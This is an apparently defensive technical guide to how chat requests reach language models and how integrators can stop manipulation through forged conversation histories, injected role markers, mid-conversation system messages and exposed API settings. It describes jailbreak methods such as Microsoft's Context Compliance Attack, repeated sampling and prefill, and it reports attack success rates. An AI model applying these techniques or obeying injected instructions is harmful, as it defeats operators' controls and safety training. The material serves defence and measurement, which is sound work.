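# Manipulating deployed language models through long conversations, prefilled replies and API settings, and how to defend against it

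## How a chat request becomes text that the model continues

A large language model is a program that takes in text and computes what text is likely to come next. Chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude run on such models. The user sees a conversation, which the model receives as one long text and extends. Anyone who can write part of that text can therefore influence the reply. Some people do this on purpose to get answers that the model's makers trained it to withhold, and researchers call such an attempt a jailbreak. Software developers can do it by accident, when a bug in their product sends the model the wrong text.

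A deployed model usually involves a provider, an integrator and an end user. The provider runs the model and offers access to it through an API (application programming interface), which lets other programs send it requests. The integrator builds a product on the model and sends requests on behalf of customers. The end user uses that product and should normally control only their own messages.

For example, an online shop that sells kitchen goods might offer a support chat. The shop is the integrator, and it pays a provider for each request. A customer writes that her kettle arrived with a cracked lid. The assistant apologises and asks for the order number. She gives it and asks for a refund.

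### From a list of messages to one sequence

The shop's software holds this exchange as a list of turns, each with a role and content. The system prompt comes first, and in it the shop tells the model to answer questions about orders and to pass large refunds to staff. The customer's complaint follows under the role "user", then the model's reply under the role "assistant", then her second message, again as "user". If the assistant looks up the order in the shop's database, the software adds the result to the list as a turn with the role "tool".

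*Chat templates*, a guide from Hugging Face, whose software many developers use to run models, explains that all models of this type, whether trained for chat or not, continue a sequence of tokens. Tokens are the numbered words or parts of words into which software splits a text. Because a model cannot process a list of messages, each chat model comes with a chat template, a set of formatting rules that turns the list into one sequence of tokens and adds special tokens around each turn to show where it begins and whose it is.

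OpenAI documents in detail the "harmony" chat template for its gpt-oss models, which are open-weight, meaning that anyone can download the parameters and run them. Each message starts with token number 200006, followed by the role, token 200008 to mark the start of the content, the content itself, and token 200007 to close the message. The kettle exchange becomes four such blocks. The template then ends the sequence with another opening token and the word "assistant", and the model continues from there by writing the reply.

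Templates differ even between closely related models. Hugging Face gives the example of Mistral-7B-Instruct and Zephyr-7B, which were trained from the same base model. Mistral-7B-Instruct's template marks where user messages begin and end, while Zephyr-7B's labels every turn with its speaker. Using the wrong markers makes a model perform much worse. If a developer leaves out the unfinished assistant turn at the end, the model may continue the user's message instead of answering it, for example by adding sentences to the shop customer's complaint when she asks for a refund.

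The roles are also ranked. For gpt-oss, OpenAI lists five in descending order of authority: system, developer, user, assistant and tool. (A system prompt in the usual sense, such as the shop's, goes into the developer message.) When instructions conflict, the model should follow the higher role. But the role markers are tokens like any others, and an older Hugging Face guide, *Templates for Chat Models*, notes that language models have no built-in handling for roles. Models follow the ranking only as far as training has taught them to. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) found that they infer who is speaking from the style of a passage more than from the role marker around it.

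### One token at a time

Given the sequence so far, the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. After "I am sorry that your kettle", the token "arrived" might get 60% and "was" 25%, with tens of thousands of others sharing the rest. The software picks one token, appends it to the sequence and runs the model again on the longer text. This goes on until the model produces a token that means "stop". If x is the whole request and y₁, y₂, … are the tokens of the reply, the probability of a complete reply is a product:

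P(y₁, y₂, …, yₙ | x) = P(y₁ | x) × P(y₂ | x, y₁) × … × P(yₙ | x, y₁, …, yₙ₋₁)

Each token's probability depends on all the tokens before it, including those the model has just produced. Choosing the next token usually involves some chance, which settings such as temperature increase or reduce, so the same request can produce different replies.

Training sets the probabilities. Developers first train a "base" model on a huge body of text. This model continues text in the same style, whether it is a recipe or an insult. They then fine-tune it (train it further) on conversations in the template's format, so that it answers like an assistant. At this stage they also train it to decline harmful requests, and afterwards the opening words of a refusal get most of the probability when a similar request appears. A provider can place separate filters around the model, but the model itself has no code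 that looks up the topic and blocks the answer, so its refusal is only a likely continuation.

An experiment by Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, fits this account. They tested 50 harmful requests on Llama 2-7B, a small open-weight model from 2023. When asked each request once, the model gave no harmful answers. They then sent each request 100 times, unchanged, at their software's default temperature. A second model, used as a judge, flagged at least one harmful answer for half of the requests; in an informal manual check, the share was about 42%. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that safety training may make harmful answers improbable without excluding them. They rightly call this a hypothesis, because nobody has validated their judge for this setting, and a small model from 2023 is weak evidence about the systems that providers sell in 2026.

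OpenAI's documentation contains a hint of the same thing. The gpt-oss models write a chain of thought, or working notes, before the final answer. OpenAI warns that it did not train these notes to the same safety standard as the answer, and that developers should not show them to users. The same parameters produce both texts, but the safety standard differs because OpenAI trained the models differently for each.

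The text in a request can also change the model's behaviour without any training. Suppose the shop places five old complaints in the request, each followed by a label such as "damaged" or "late", and then adds a sixth complaint without one. The model will usually supply a fitting label, because the examples have made that kind of continuation more likely. Researchers call this in-context learning, and integrators rely on it. Similarly, a history full of replies in a certain manner makes another reply in that manner more likely. When Nguyen and colleagues placed twenty invented question-and-answer pairs with harmful answers before each request, the share of requests that obtained a harmful answer rose from 24% to 44% on Vicuna-7B but stayed at zero on Llama 2-7B.

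### The caller resends everything

When the customer sends her second message, the model has no memory of the first. Anthropic's *Using the Messages API* describes its main API as stateless by default, so the caller sends the full conversation history with each request. In the guide's examples, a request containing only a greeting uses 12 input tokens, and one containing the greeting, the reply and a new question uses 30. OpenAI's guide to conversation state likewise calls each text generation request "independent and stateless", and Google's *Manage application history* tells developers to store the history themselves and choose what to include in each call.

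Providers can also store the conversation history themselves. OpenAI can chain a new request to a stored earlier response, and Anthropic is testing message threads that expire five minutes after the last request. This saves the integrator some work but does not give the model a memory, and OpenAI still bills all the earlier tokens in the chain as input.

The caller also edits the model's earlier replies before sending them back. For gpt-oss, OpenAI instructs developers to delete the chain of thought from a finished turn before they resend it, and to replace the token that ended the reply with the ordinary end-of-message token. The chain of thought stays in only while the model is in the middle of using a tool. So even in a correct integration, the "assistant" turns are the caller's version of what the model wrote.

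The caller doesn't have to report the earlier conversation truthfully. Anthropic's guide tells developers that they can write earlier assistant messages themselves, which is useful, for example, for showing the model the tone a shop prefers. The template wraps these messages in the same markers as genuine ones, so the same words produce the same tokens. The sequence contains no signature or record of who wrote each turn.

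A model may still notice that a passage does not sound like its own writing. Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, tested this with harmless questions of taste, such as whether the model prefers independent or blockbuster games. They inserted text into the assistant's side of the conversation that argued against the model's usual choice, then asked the model whether any of its earlier content had come from outside. Claude Opus 4.5 detected 9% to 35% of the insertions, depending on their position, and raised no false alarms. More elaborate questioning brought detection of tampered reasoning up to 95%. The main cue was mismatched style. Because the model is guessing from the text when asked, an integrator cannot treat its answer as a check.

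### Attacks and careless integrations

In an attack, someone hostile controls a field of the request. Suppose the shop's web page stores the conversation in the customer's browser and sends it back with every message. A dishonest customer can edit the assistant's earlier turn to promise a full refund, then ask the assistant to honour it. The customer is then controlling a part of the request that the integrator should control.

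In a careless integration, nobody is hostile, but a developer fills in a field wrongly or exposes one by mistake. According to OpenAI's guide, GPT-5.5 may treat an interim update as its final answer, and the first thing to check is whether the developer's software has preserved the "phase" field of each assistant message. If the shop's software saves only the text of each turn and drops that field, a customer may read that the assistant is looking into her order and then hear nothing more.

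Developer mistakes often make deliberate manipulation possible. The refund trick works only because the shop stored the conversation history where customers could edit it. But the two problems call for different evidence. A developer can find a mistake such as a dropped field by running ordinary conversations and reading the results, but will never learn from them what a determined customer could do.

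### Attack success rate

Testers send a model a set of harmful requests, with or without some manipulation, and count how often it complies. The attack success rate is the share of those requests that get a harmful answer, for a stated number of attempts and a stated judge. The judge, which decides whether an answer is harmful, can be a person, a list of phrases or another model.

Published rates do not all follow this definition. The *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026) divides the number of violating responses by the number of responses evaluated. Many other studies count a request as a success if any one of several responses is harmful. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, show how much hangs on the difference. If a request succeeds with probability p on each independent attempt, the chance of at least one success in K attempts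 is

1 − (1 − p)ᴷ

If each attempt has a 1% chance of success, the chance of at least one success is about 60% after 90 attempts and 98% after 392. The figure of 392 comes from an earlier study that reported success rates of 89% for its own method and 31% for a rival on the same model, but its own method had 392 responses per request to choose from and the rival had one. Chouldechova and colleagues also sent 160 unaltered test requests to Llama 2-7B fifty times each at a very high temperature, and obtained a success rate of 83%. The best of 17 jailbreak methods in the benchmark that supplied those requests had scored 88%, under a somewhat different judge.

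The choice of judge can affect the measured success rate even more than the number of attempts. Nguyen and colleagues tested an attack that translates requests into languages with little training data, such as Zulu and Scots Gaelic. Its success rate was 96.0% when the judge looked only for the absence of refusal phrases, but 2.7% when a language model also judged whether the answer was specific and convincing. When they read 50 of the final responses from one model, 31 were translations of the request back into English. Using the same judge for every system isn't enough for a fair comparison, since the judge may err more often on one system's style of answer than on another's. In an example from Chouldechova and colleagues, two systems each give harmful answers half of the time, but a judge with 80% accuracy on each system reports rates of 46% for one and 60% for the other.

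The 160 requests that Chouldechova and colleagues reused include one for tips on adult dating apps. They judged that only one of the ten requests about political activities would clearly break OpenAI's policy if the model complied. Even Llama 2-7B, one of the safest models in that benchmark, had answered 31% of the requests on the first attempt without any attack, so some of the 83% must be proper answers to harmless questions. MLCommons asks readers to compare every attack success rate with the rate of unsafe responses to the same requests without the attack.

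## Deciding who may set each part of a request

An integrator can list everything a request contains and decide who may write each item. This can block many attacks before the model sees any text, because an attacker needs a field to write in.

A request contains more than the conversation. It names the model and can switch on paid options. It describes tools, such as the kitchen shop's order lookup, that the model can call through the integrator's software. It caps the length of the reply in tokens and may specify an output format. It can also set sampling parameters, such as temperature, and reasoning settings, which control how long the model works on a problem before it answers. Some models also accept a prefill, text that the caller supplies as the opening of the model's reply.

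Only the software around the model can enforce decisions about these fields. According to OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's public description of how its models should behave, the application always sets the role and settings of a message. The model cannot detect whether there is an end user other than the developer. If a visitor to the shop's website writes the system prompt, the model will treat the visitor's words as the shop's.

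The assignments below suit three common deployments: a chat app that the provider runs itself, a product that an integrator builds on a provider's API, and an open-weight model that a team hosts on its own machines.

| Part of the request | Provider's own chat app | Product on a provider's API | Self-hosted open-weight model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat template and role markers | Provider | Provider | Hosting team |
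| System prompt | Provider | Integrator's server | Hosting team's server |
| Text of user turns | End user | End user | End user |
| Role label of each turn | Provider | Integrator's server | Hosting team's server |
| Assistant turns | Provider's stored record | Integrator's stored record | Hosting team's stored record |
| Prefill | Provider | Integrator's server, if the model accepts it | Hosting team's server, if the product needs it |
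| Tool definitions | Provider; end user may switch offered tools on or off | Integrator's server | Hosting team's server |
| Tool results | The tool; provider adds the label | The tool; integrator's server adds the label | The tool; hosting team's server adds the label |
| Model and paid options | Provider; end user picks from a list | Integrator's server | Hosting team's server |
| Sampling parameters | Provider | Integrator's server, if the model accepts them | Hosting team's server |
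| Output format | Provider | Integrator's server | Hosting team's server |
| Token limit | Provider | Integrator's server | Hosting team's server |
| Reasoning settings | Provider; end user picks from a menu | Integrator's server | Hosting team's server |

End users write their own messages and sometimes choose settings from a menu. ChatGPT, for example, lets paying users select a thinking level such as Standard or Extended. An integrator can offer similar choices safely if the browser sends only the name of the choice and the server looks up the setting. The shop might let customers pick "short" or "detailed" answers, and its server would convert each choice into a token limit the shop had already set.

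A team that hosts its own model is also responsible for the chat template, which someone else maintains for an integrator. The measures in the last column protect only the team's own service, because anyone who downloads the same parameters can run the model elsewhere and set every field.

### When the server forwards whatever the browser sends

Suppose the shop's developer writes the support chat so that the customer's browser assembles the whole request and sends it to the shop's server as JSON, a standard text format for structured data. The server adds the shop's secret API key and passes everything else to the provider unchanged. The key stays on the server because anyone who obtained it could send requests at the shop's expense. The chat works, and tests with ordinary customers won't reveal a fault.

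But a visitor can send the server any JSON. One visitor might replace the system prompt and use the shop's account as a free general-purpose assistant. Another might invent earlier replies, describe new tools or change the sampling parameters. The key is still secret, but the server uses it to authenticate any visitor's request.

The cost alone can be serious. Suppose the shop uses Claude Opus 5.5, which costs $20 per million output tokens according to Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes* (2026). A 300-token answer about a kettle then costs 0.6 cents. A visitor who controls the request can choose Claude Fable 5.2 instead, switch on its fast mode at $80 per million output tokens, and raise the token limit to the maximum of 128,000. A reply that reaches that limit costs $10.24, about 1,700 times as much.

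A developer who notices that visitors can replace the system prompt might make the server overwrite that field but still forward the list of messages. This can leave the worst of the problem in place, because newer Claude models accept messages with the role "system" inside that list. Anthropic's *Mid-conversation system messages and tool changes* explains that such a message outranks the end user and takes precedence over the original system prompt for the turns that follow. A visitor who can add one can therefore give instructions that take precedence over the shop's.

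The half-repaired server may also become vulnerable to this trick when the shop upgrades its model, even if the server code stays the same. AWS's *Mid-conversation system messages* lists Claude Opus 4.8 and the Claude 5 family as supporting such messages on Amazon's Bedrock service, and other models there return an error when a request contains one, so the trick fails on them. One of Bedrock's interfaces also takes the switches for experimental features in the body of the request, whereas Anthropic's own API takes them in a separate header. A server that forwards the body to that interface therefore lets whoever wrote the body set those switches too.

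### A server that builds the request itself

In the repaired design, the browser sends the shop two things, an identifier for the conversation and the customer's new text:

`{"conversation_id": "c-48213", "text": "My kettle arrived with a cracked lid."}`

The server then does the rest:

1. It checks the customer's session and confirms that the conversation belongs to her.
2. It compares the JSON with a schema, a formal description of the permitted fields, and rejects the request if it contains any other field.
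3. It checks that the text is a plain string and no longer than a fixed limit.
4. It loads the earlier turns from the shop's own records.
5. It creates a new request with the shop's model, system prompt, tools and settings, and adds the customer's text as the last user turn.
6. It returns only the text of the reply to the browser.

The first check matters because the identifier does not prove who sent it. Without the check, a customer could read or continue another customer's conversation by sending its identifier.

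Rejecting unknown fields is safer over time than ignoring them. The two are equally safe when the developer first writes the code, but a later version might merge the browser's JSON into the outgoing request, and a field that used to be ignored would then take effect. Rejections also leave a trace in the logs when somebody is probing. The provider's validation is not a substitute, because although Anthropic's API rejects fields it does not recognise, the fields that a hostile visitor wants to set are all legitimate ones.

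The test for a plain string also stops customers from forging tool results. In Anthropic's API, a message's content can be either a string or a list of typed blocks, and tool results are sent as blocks inside messages with the role "user". If the server accepts a list where it expects text, a customer can send what looks like a result from the shop's order database, such as a record that staff have approved a large refund. Correctly labelling the message as the customer's does not prevent this, because tool results are sent under the same role.

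The shop also needs its own length limit, since providers set theirs for the most demanding customers. In October 2026 Anthropic raised its maximum request size from 32 to 128 megabytes, and its current models accept up to a million tokens. A support chat needs far less. If the shop limits each message to 2,000 characters (about 500 tokens of English), each reply to 500 tokens and each conversation to 30 exchanges, a conversation can't grow much beyond 30,000 tokens.

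These checks don't cover what the text means, so a customer can still try to talk the model into giving her a refund she isn't owed. OpenAI's Model Spec gives the example of a car dealer's chatbot whose user tells it to ignore its instructions and sell a car for one dollar. The model should refuse, but the dealer should also have the sales software check the price, so that a wrong answer from the model cannot complete a sale. Similarly, the shop's refund tool should enforce the refund limit in code.

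### Customer text that looks like a role marker

Even when the server controls the role labels, a customer might try to supply one inside her own text, and on a self-hosted model this can work. Each special token that marks a turn has a written spelling. Template software commonly assembles the whole conversation as one string, with these markers spelled out, and then converts the string into tokens. If a customer types a marker's spelling into the chat, the conversion may produce the real special token. The model then receives a turn boundary that the server never placed, and the text after it can appear under a role the customer chose.

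The hosting team can prevent this by converting each message's text to tokens separately, with special-token recognition switched off, and then inserting the real markers by number. The customer's imitation then becomes ordinary tokens for brackets and letters. To test the protection, the team can put each marker's spelling into a user message, convert the message, and check that none of the reserved numbers, such as 200006 for gpt-oss, appears in the result. On a hosted API, the provider does the conversion, and the integrator has to rely on it being done properly.

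A related problem arises when the server combines text from several people in one message. Suppose a customer forwards an email from a courier and the server pastes it between quotation marks below her question. A quotation mark in the email can end the quotation early, so that the rest of the email reads as part of her request. Anthropic recommends placing such third-party text in a JSON object. JSON puts a backslash before any quotation mark inside a string, so the email cannot close the string that contains it. However, JSON leaves angle brackets and vertical bars unchanged, and many role markers use those characters, so a hosting team needs protection against role markers as well as JSON encoding.

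Neither of them stops a customer from imitating a system message in ordinary words. Ye and colleagues found that models go more by style than by markers, so a model may give the imitation too much weight even though escaping guarantees that it receives the right labels.

### Keeping customer text out of system messages

Integrators sometimes put customers' words into the system prompt. For example, a developer who wants the assistant to greet customers by name may have the server insert each customer's name from their profile into the system prompt. If a customer enters instructions in place of her name, the model receives them with the same authority as the shop's own instructions. Delivery notes, product reviews and file names can carry instructions into the system prompt in the same way.

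The fix is to keep such gaps out of the system prompt and supply the data elsewhere. In the Model Spec, the user role covers input from end users and is also a catch-all for data the developer wants to give the model. The server can put the customer's name in a user turn as a JSON value, and the system prompt can tell the model where to find the name and to treat it only as a name.

Developers can make the same mistake with mid-conversation system messages, because software often creates them automatically from events during a conversation. Anthropic warns developers not to put tool output, retrieved documents or web content in them, since the model follows system content as the operator's instructions. It does permit user text in one case. When a user types something while the model is still running tools, the application may relay it in a system message, labeled as coming from the user,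 so that the model fits it into the work in progress.

A public product should avoid using this exception. The introduction identifies the words as the user's, but the role still gives them the operator's authority, and a customer can make it unclear where the quotation ends. Anthropic advises against the practice for Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Haiku 5.5. It has trained both models to resist instructions hidden in tool results, and they may treat a system message placed directly after a tool result as one of these and ignore it. For these models, the application adds the user's words as a separate text block after the tool results, within the same user message. A shop can do this with every model, though at worst the assistant will interrupt its order lookup to answer the new message first.

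### How developers train models to rank instructions

Even with the labels in place, the model has to decide what to do when the shop and the customer want different things. In *The Instruction Hierarchy* (2024), Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI trained GPT-3.5 Turbo to handle such conflicts. They generated conversations in which a lower-ranked message either fitted the system message or conflicted with it, and trained the model to follow the instructions that fitted and to answer as though it had never seen the ones that conflicted. The model became more robust to attacks, including kinds that were not in its training data.

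OpenAI's Model Spec now defines the ranking in more detail. Root rules come only from the document, and nobody can override them in a conversation. System instructions, which only OpenAI can give, rank next, followed by the developer's instructions, the user's instructions, and finally guidelines, which are defaults that context can override without an explicit instruction. Assistant messages, tool messages and quoted text have no authority of their own. Anthropic, by contrast, uses "system" for the developer's instructions.

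To apply the ranking, the model collects every possible instruction, meaning the rules in the Model Spec and all unquoted text in system, developer and user messages. It then discards an instruction if it conflicts with the wording or intent of a higher one, if a later message at the same level replaces it, or if it seems to be a mistake. Suppose the shop's prompt tells the model to pass refund requests above £50 to staff. A customer asks for answers in German, then asks for English instead, and then demands an immediate refund of £200. The model should answer in English, because her later request replaces the earlier one, and pass the refund request to staff, because the shop outranks her. If she pastes in a quoted email that contains orders to the assistant, the model should ignore those orders unless someone with authority has told it to act on the email.

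A user's wish can override a higher-ranking party's rule, since many of the rules are only defaults. In OpenAI's *our approach to the model spec*, the model should generally roast a user who asks for it, even though a low-ranking policy discourages abuse. But it should refuse to help a user make a bomb, because no user or developer can lift the rule against it.

OpenAI has adjusted the scheme several times. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) record that the system level had the same authority as the fixed rules until September 2025, when OpenAI placed the fixed rules above it. A month later, OpenAI allowed models to give relevant tool outputs implicit authority when this fits what the user wants and avoids unintended side effects. This makes agents more useful, but it means an integrator can't assume that the model will ignore every instruction in a tool result.

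The latest revision of OpenAI's Model Spec dates from 29 October 2026. According to Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026), OpenAI sets the limits, developers direct their applications within them, and users steer the model within both. The blogger thezvi compared the new text with the old one in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* and found the chain of command fundamentally unchanged. CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines* reports OpenAI as saying that its current models do not yet fully reflect the document, so it describes OpenAI's aims and gives integrators no guarantee of how the models will behave.

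### How reliably models follow the ranking

Recent tests found large differences between models. *How Language Models Choose Sides* (2026) gave eight models 41 pairs of conflicting instructions about matters such as the language, format or tone of a reply. In one condition, the system message contained one instruction and the user message its opposite, while in a control condition the user message contained both. Comparing the two conditions shows whether putting an instruction in the system message makes a model more likely to follow it, or whether the model tends to follow that instruction anyway.

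Three models followed the system message more than the control predicted. Gemma-4-31B showed the largest effect, at +0.45, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b scored +0.20. Two models showed no effect of position. The other three (two Llama models and Qwen2.5-7B) followed an instruction less when it came from the system message, with scores between −0.15 and −0.29. When the user's message was phrased like a jailbreak, the two Llama models almost never obeyed the system message.

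This matters for integrators who host small open-weight models, since on some of them an instruction may carry less weight in the system prompt than in a user message. The study is a weaker guide to large commercial models. It also tested harmless preferences, and a model that lets a customer override the system prompt on bullet points might still follow it on refunds. *IH-Benchmark* (2026) tested leading models on conflicts between system and user messages, and between user messages and text returned by a tool. It too found that robustness varied across models and between the two kinds of conflict.

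An integrator can run a similar test on its own prompt. *Language Shapes Instruction Hierarchy Compliance in Multilingual LLMs* (2026) offers a useful design, with 78,894 cases in six languages. Each case has one version with only the higher-ranked instruction and another that adds a contradictory lower-ranked one, so a tester can tell whether a model fails because of the conflict or because it can't do the task. The competing instructions can also be in different languages. A shop that writes its system prompt in English and serves customers in Polish should test that combination.

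Scoring such a test with another language model is risky. *IF-RewardBench* (2026) examined models that judge how well replies follow instructions. When system and user messages conflicted, the judges tended to prefer the reply that obeyed the user and broke the system prompt. On a set of examples with many such conflicts, most judges did significantly worse than random guessing. A shop that relied on one of them could count its failures as successes. A short program is a better judge when the rule is one it can check, such as whether the assistant called the refund tool with an amount above £50.

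### Review, versions and rollback for system prompts

People who are allowed to write the system prompt can also do damage with it. Two incidents in 2025 involved Grok, a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI. Grok answers users who mention it on the social network X.

For several hours on 14 May 2025, Grok brought up "white genocide" in South Africa in replies to posts about other subjects. xAI said on X that someone had bypassed its review process and made an unauthorised change to the bot's prompt at about 3:15 that morning, Pacific time, to make it give a particular response on a political topic. xAI promised to publish Grok's system prompts on GitHub, add checks to prevent employees from changing the prompt without review, and set up a round-the-clock monitoring team.

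In July, Grok praised Hitler and posted antisemitic remarks. According to xAI, an update late on 7 July to code upstream of the model had restored outdated instructions for 16 hours. These told Grok not to be afraid of offending politically correct people and to reflect the tone of the post it was answering. xAI said the underlying language model was not the cause. It removed the instructions, tested the repaired system on simulations of the threads that had triggered the replies, and said it would add monitoring, introduce new checks before each release and publish the new prompt.

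Both explanations are xAI's own, but if they are right, the two failures call for different controls. Mandatory review by a second person would address the first. In July, the harmful instructions came from another part of the software, so a reviewer who read only the main prompt file could have missed them. Reviewers need to see the complete request as the model receives it. The instruction to reflect the tone of a post also let people with no access to Grok's prompt influence its behaviour, and when those people were extremists, Grok followed them. Reviewers should check whether any line in a system prompt tells the model to base its behaviour on text that outsiders write.

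Other settings need the same control, because an accidental change can last for weeks. On 10 January 2026, OpenAI shortened the thinking time of GPT-5.2 in ChatGPT and by mistake also lowered the Extended level, which it restored on 4 February. In June 2025, it withdrew a new version of its o4-mini model less than a week after release because automated monitoring had detected an increase in content flags. Providers benefit from having both this kind of monitoring and an earlier version to return to.

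The shop can keep its system prompt, tool definitions and settings together in version control, which records every change, and have a second person approve each one. Before release, the shop runs a fixed set of test conversations through the complete system, including some with hostile customers. The server records the version number with every request so staff can identify which customers received replies under a faulty version. Someone on duty needs the permission and the means to restore the previous version immediately.

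A rollback also has to reach conversations that are already open, which takes extra work on some models. Claude Fable 5.2 returns its reasoning in signed blocks, which the caller sends back with the next request. If the system prompt has changed since then, the API rejects the request. Anthropic lets callers opt to drop the affected blocks, and it also suggests keeping the old prompt and adding the new instruction as a mid-conversation system message. The second method suits routine changes. After a serious fault, the shop should start a new conversation, because the model may imitate the faulty prompt's replies if they remain in the history.

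## Verifying that the conversation history is genuine

A forged turn is an assistant message in the conversation history that the model never wrote, or that someone changed afterward. For example, a customer can edit a shop's chat history to show that the assistant promised a refund. People who want prohibited content can also invent a reply in which the assistant has already agreed to help.

Safety training makes a model most likely to refuse at the start of its reply to a harmful request, so someone who argues with the model has to overcome that training at this point. A forger doesn't need to persuade the model, because the forged history can show the assistant already agreeing. The model will then probably go on agreeing, since that is the most likely continuation. Ranking roles by authority gives little protection, because a forged turn need not contain any instruction. Assistant messages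 have no authority in OpenAI's scheme, but they still affect which words come next.

### The Context Compliance Attack

In *Jailbreaking is (Mostly) Simpler Than You Think*, Russinovich and Salem (2025) of Microsoft measured how well this works. They call the method the Context Compliance Attack. The tester raises a sensitive subject, inserts one invented assistant turn that discusses it and offers to go further, and then simply accepts the offer in the final message. Unlike many earlier attacks, this one needs no automated search for effective wording, and it fits in a single request.

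The two researchers tried 11 tasks, ranging from drug synthesis and ransomware to a rant full of swearing. They ran each task up to five times per model, checked the outputs by hand, and counted a task as completed if any attempt produced the content. Microsoft's *Jailbreaking is (mostly) simpler than you think* (2025), a blog post about the work, gives results for 20 models on ten of the tasks. Eight models completed all ten, including two versions each of Llama 3.1 and Gemini. Ten others, among them GPT-4o, o1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, completed six to nine. Only the two Llama 2 models completed none.

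These numbers probably overstate the effect of the forged turn. The researchers report no comparison with the same requests sent without it, and many models would write a profane rant about inflation if asked directly. Counting the best of five attempts also raises the success rate, although most tasks succeeded on the first attempt. But 17 of the 20 models also produced a recipe for the poison ricin, which is hard to explain by lax rules alone. All the models date from March 2025 or earlier, so the results don't show how current models would respond.

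Russinovich and Salem also noticed that after a model gave a harmful answer on one subject, it became more likely to discuss related ones. They give no figures for this, but one would expect it, because the harmful answer is now a genuine part of the conversation history.

The researchers recommend that providers either store conversations on their own servers or sign them cryptographically. Signing costs less than storing every user's chats. Microsoft says that Copilot and ChatGPT are not susceptible to forged histories because both services store the conversation themselves. For open-weight models, the researchers suggest building the signature check into the model. This is unlikely to stop a determined attacker, because a model running on the attacker's machine would have to sign its own replies, so the attacker would have the signing key too.

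### Storing, signing or distrusting the history

The right defence depends on who might forge the history. For the shop, that is its customers, and it controls the server between them and the model. The simplest solution is to store every conversation on that server and ignore any history the browser sends, as in the repaired design described earlier. Storage costs little at this scale, since a conversation at the shop's limit of 30,000 tokens is about 120 kilobytes of text. The shop must then protect the stored chats and delete them when it should.

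Signing suits an integrator that doesn't want to store conversations, for example because it has promised users not to. The browser holds the conversation instead, and the server checks on each request that nobody has changed it.

Some products have to accept a history they can't verify, such as a conversation that a user imports from another company's assistant. The server can then put the whole exchange inside a user turn, encoded as JSON and introduced as a transcript that the user supplied, so that the model doesn't receive it as its own earlier words. Software should also check any promise in the transcript against the integrator's records before acting on it. If a filter screens the conversation, it has to read all of it, because the last message in Microsoft's attack only accepts an offer and contains nothing that a filter would flag on its own. Putting the history in a user turn is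 the weakest of the three defences, because the imported text still influences the reply.

Verifying the history is harder for a provider, since anyone can open an account and send requests directly. The provider could refuse assistant turns it has not signed, but honest developers write such turns to show the model a preferred tone or to continue a conversation that began on another model. Providers therefore generally accept unsigned turns and have to rely on the model's training and on filters.

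### A signature chain

A keyed hash, such as HMAC-SHA256, turns a secret key and a text of any length into a short tag. Any change to the text gives a different tag, and nobody can compute the right one without the key. Suppose the shop's server holds a key k and writes H for the keyed hash. It computes a starting tag from the conversation's identifier and the customer's account, and then one tag for each turn:

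t₀ = H(k; identifier, account)

tᵢ = H(k; tᵢ₋₁, roleᵢ, contentᵢ)

The server sends the browser the latest tag with each reply. When the customer writes again, the browser returns all the earlier turns and that tag. The server recomputes the chain from t₀ and continues only if the final tag matches the one the browser returned. It then adds the customer's new message, calls the model, and computes tags for the message and the reply.

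Here is a short conversation with invented two-character tags (real ones have 64 characters):

| Turn | Role | Content | Tag |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | user | The kettle's lid is cracked | 7c |
| 2 | assistant | Apologises and asks for the order number | 19 |
| 3 | user | Gives the number and asks whether to keep the box | e4 |
| 4 | assistant | "Yes, please do." | 52 |

If the customer edits turn 2 so that it promises a refund, the server still gets 7c for turn 1 but then gets, say, b0 instead of 19. The tag for turn 3 depends on the tag for turn 2, so it changes too, and the last result is no longer 52. The same happens if she inserts a turn, swaps two turns or relabels one of her own messages as the assistant's. She can't add a forged reply at the end either, because she would need a tag for it and doesn't have the key.

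If each turn were signed separately, a genuine reply would remain valid wherever it was placed. The customer could delete turn 3, write a new message asking whether she should expect a full refund, and put the assistant's genuine "Yes, please do" after it. The chain prevents this because each tag covers everything before it. The starting tag prevents her from presenting a conversation from another account.

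The chain can't detect a rollback. If the customer sends only turns 1 and 2 with the tag 19, the check succeeds because the server issued that tag for exactly those turns. She can use this to remove a refusal from the history, or ask the same question repeatedly until she gets an answer she likes. If the model wrongly promises a refund 2% of the time, 50 tries from the same point give her a 64% chance of at least one promise.

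To catch rollbacks, the server has to keep track of the latest position of each conversation. It can do this by storing only the newest tag, which takes 32 bytes, and rejecting any request with a different tag. It must check and replace the stored tag in a single step, or two requests sent at the same moment could both pass. An integrator that wants to let customers regenerate an answer can allow a few returns to an earlier tag and count them.

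A valid chain shows who wrote each turn, but a customer can still falsely claim in her own message that the assistant promised her money, and the server will correctly sign that message as hers. The refund tool therefore still needs its limit enforced in code.

### Histories that providers store

OpenAI offers two ways to store the conversation history on its servers. The first is to link each request to a stored earlier response. OpenAI keeps these responses for 30 days by default, but the integrator can turn storage off. The second is to create a conversation object, which has a permanent identifier and no 30-day limit, and can be used across sessions and devices.

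Both prevent a customer from editing stored turns, as long as the integrator keeps the identifiers on its server. If the browser specifies which response to continue from, the customer can go back to an earlier one and start a new branch, which OpenAI allows. The same interface accepts a history that the caller writes out in full, so these options protect an integrator from its customers but don't protect OpenAI from a hostile account holder.

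Chaining responses can also drop a developer's instructions by accident. According to OpenAI's *Compact a response*, the instructions sent with one response do not carry over to the next. If the shop's software sends its rules with only the first message, the assistant will follow them in its first reply and then answer the refund request without them. A developer who tests only single questions won't notice the problem.

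Anthropic's message threads, in beta since 2 November 2026, also keep the conversation on the server, so later requests contain only the new messages. Anthropic presents them as a way to send smaller requests and get faster replies, and makes no claim about forgery. Threads expire after five minutes without a request, and Anthropic deletes them within an hour of their last use. If a customer spends ten minutes looking for her order number, the shop will have to supply the history again, so it still needs its own trustworthy record.

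### Anthropic's check on thinking blocks

Recent Claude models return their reasoning in signed, encrypted blocks that Anthropic calls "thinking blocks". With Claude Fable 5.1, Anthropic began to check that the conversation before each block has not changed since the model produced the block.

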